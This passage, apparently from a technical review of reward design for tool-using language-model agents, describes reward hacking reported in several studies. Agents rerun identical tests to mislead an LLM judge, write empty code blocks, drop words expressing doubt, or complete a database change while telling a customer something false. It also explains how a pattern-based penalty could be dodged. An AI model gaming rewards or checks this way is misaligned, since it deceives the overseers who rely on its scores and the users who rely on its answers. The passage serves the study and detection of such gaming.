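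The condition is weak because a single matching word can be enough to meet it. The scoring model has no fixed scale, and Gong and colleagues cap the total reward at 3. A mostly wrong answer with an F1 score of 0.1 could earn 2.1 if its reasoning scored 10, while a perfect answer with a reasoning score of 0 would earn 1. It is not clear whether reasoning scores that high occurred in training.

The scoring model may also have learned to penalize expressions of doubt. Gong's group trained it on pairs of poor rollouts and repaired versions, and accepted a repaired version only if it contained no words such as "maybe", "unsure" or "recheck". The model being trained could then raise its score by leaving out these words, or by not checking its work. AutoTraj's responses averaged 251 tokens, compared with 531 for the version without the reasoning bonus. The shorter responses may reflect efficiency,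 but they could also mean that the model had stopped checking its work.

### Penalties without bonuses

An agent cannot accumulate reward from a term that is never positive. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses such a term to stop agents from exploiting another auxiliary reward. Its agents repair software and work in a command-line terminal. The outcome reward is +1 or −1, and so is the reward for each stage of the work, such as finding the fault or testing the repair. The stage rewards have a weight of 0.5 if the agent completes the task and 0.2 if it does not.

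A language model judges some of the stages, and an agent can mislead it. For example, if a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and test the program, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything. A separate program therefore looks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. It caps the reward for such steps at −1 and adds nothing for clean commands. In a completed task, a useless command in a successful stage receives −1 instead of 1.5.

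Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 30 steps with and without this penalty. The model solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when trained with the penalty and 49.4% when trained without it. Without the penalty, repeated commands became 66.8% more common than in the starting model, and the model made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with the penalty. It ran commands that only printed text or reread the same file, which almost disappeared with the penalty.

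This is stronger evidence than most ablations provide, because it measures the exploit as well as the score. However, it comes from only one training run per condition. The exploit also arose from the stage reward, so the result does not show that an agent trained only on outcomes would need the penalty.

The penalty targets commands that accomplish nothing, whereas Li and colleagues' deduction targets code that fails. Under this penalty, an agent can try a risky command and learn from the error without losing reward. But a fixed list of patterns covers only the tricks its designers thought of. An agent might avoid detection by changing an irrelevant detail in each repeated command. The penalty can also apply to legitimate repetition, such as checking twice whether a long job has finished.

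Lean4AgenticRL limits its auxiliary rewards in another way, using them only when no rollout in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. Other groups use only the outcome reward, so the stage reward cannot compete with it where the outcome gives the clearest signal. But when every rollout fails, the auxiliary rewards determine the entire update, so a misleading stage reward can do the most damage in these groups.

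### Rewarding only the finished task

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no auxiliary reward. Its agents handle retail and airline requests by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. A rollout earns 1 if the agent completes the task according to the rules, and 0 otherwise.

They argue that rewards for format, matching tool names or successful execution can discourage trial and error. A conversation can take many routes to the right result, and a reward for the result treats them all alike. It also gives the agent nothing for valid syntax alone. Feng and colleagues made a similar choice for ReTool.

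A plain reward has a drawback when the model rarely succeeds. Zhao and colleagues sample eight rollouts per task, and at a success rate of 1%, all eight would fail 92% of the time. They therefore start with supervised training on about 2,000 examples, so using a plain reward still requires teaching the model how to call tools.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 67.3 on the retail tasks and 45.4 on the airline tasks of TAU2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The scores also depend on the supervised examples and the simulated customers, so they are weak evidence that the reward helped.

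How well a plain reward works also depends on how it defines success. The original training tasks also required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao's group removed this requirement because it made it harder for the model to learn to use the tools. An agent could then earn the full reward by changing the database correctly, even if it told the customer something false.

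### Teaching the format without a reward

Supervised examples can teach the format before reinforcement learning begins. AutoTraj's ablation suggests that they sometimes produce most of the improvement. After supervised training alone, its model averaged 28.84 on the four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the format and answer rewards, but without the reasoning bonus, raised this only to 28.97. Hong and colleagues also relied on worked examples for DeepEyesV2 after their model learned to write empty code blocks. However, Qian and colleagues' models mostly did worse with a supervised stage.

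Another option is to return an error message and let the model try again, as Ma and colleagues do when their software cannot read a request to crop an image. The model may give at most five responses per question, so a malformed request uses up one of these but has no separate penalty. With a reward only for correct answers, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with the tool rose from 41.9% to 65.4%. The model scored 6.4 points lower with the tool than without it at the start of training, but 2.0 points higher by the end. It thus learned to work with the tool without a format reward, although it already supported tool calls in general.

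*Constrained decoding* prevents the model from writing malformed calls. A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens. While the model writes a tool call, the software removes every token that would break the required format. It can allow only the names of available tools and require a number where the tool expects one. Every call would then earn the same reward for validity, so that reward would have no effect under GRPO.

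The constraint does not ensure that the model chooses the right tool or values, or that it calls a tool at the right time. A model that would have written an unreadable request may instead write a valid but useless one. Removing tokens also changes the probabilities from which the model samples. The training update should use these changed probabilities, or it will miscalculate how likely each choice was. A model trained with the constraint may also depend on it and write malformed calls without it.

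AutoTraj, Agent World Model and LexiHorizon let the model write malformed calls and then penalize them, so their results do not show how constrained decoding would compare. A useful experiment would train three copies of the same model, one with a format reward, one with error messages and one with constrained decoding, then test each copy with and without constrained decoding.

### Checking for gaming during training

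The simplest check is to plot each auxiliary reward separately against accuracy on tasks outside the training set. If the execution reward keeps rising while accuracy stays flat or falls, the model may be collecting the reward without solving more tasks. A combined reward can hide this, because a rise in one term can offset a fall in another.

Testing the model with and without its tools shows how much of an improvement comes from tool use. Ma and colleagues did this every 80 training updates. Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.4 points with the tool and 15.0 points without it, so the first figure alone would overstate the tool's contribution by including general progress. Measuring call gains and call harms separately shows whether extra calls help, which can't be determined from the number of calls.

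Even a call gain may be misleading, since the answer can change for reasons unrelated to the call. Ma and colleagues asked human reviewers and another AI model whether the cropped image had helped each time. Both judged that it had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL's 187 call gains but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's 82.

Other measurements should match the exploit that a particular reward invites:

| Reward | What to measure |
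|---|---|
| Bonus for writing code | Blocks that are empty, contain only comments or print a constant |
| Reward for code that runs | Code length, trivial blocks and exception handlers that hide errors |
| Bonus for each tool call | Repeated calls, and calls made after the model has found the answer |
| Reward for correct format | Length and content of the reasoning, and accuracy when the grader ignores format |

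A change in one of these measures is a reason to read some rollouts, but it does not prove gaming. Code can become shorter because the model found a simpler solution, and an agent may repeat a search because the first one timed out. It also helps to record how often the auxiliary terms alone determine a group's advantages, since a small weight does not limit their effect in those groups.

An auxiliary reward can also rise before accuracy because the model is making progress. Wang's group tracked one task, playing chess with text-matching rules, while training its 27-billion-parameter model. The starting model passed two of eight stages, the version saved after 40 steps passed four of seven, and the version saved after 80 steps passed five of six, but all three failed the task. After 120 steps, the model passed all five stages and solved it. A plot of the rewards up to step 80 would have looked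 much like reward hacking, and only someone who read the rollouts could have seen that the model was improving.
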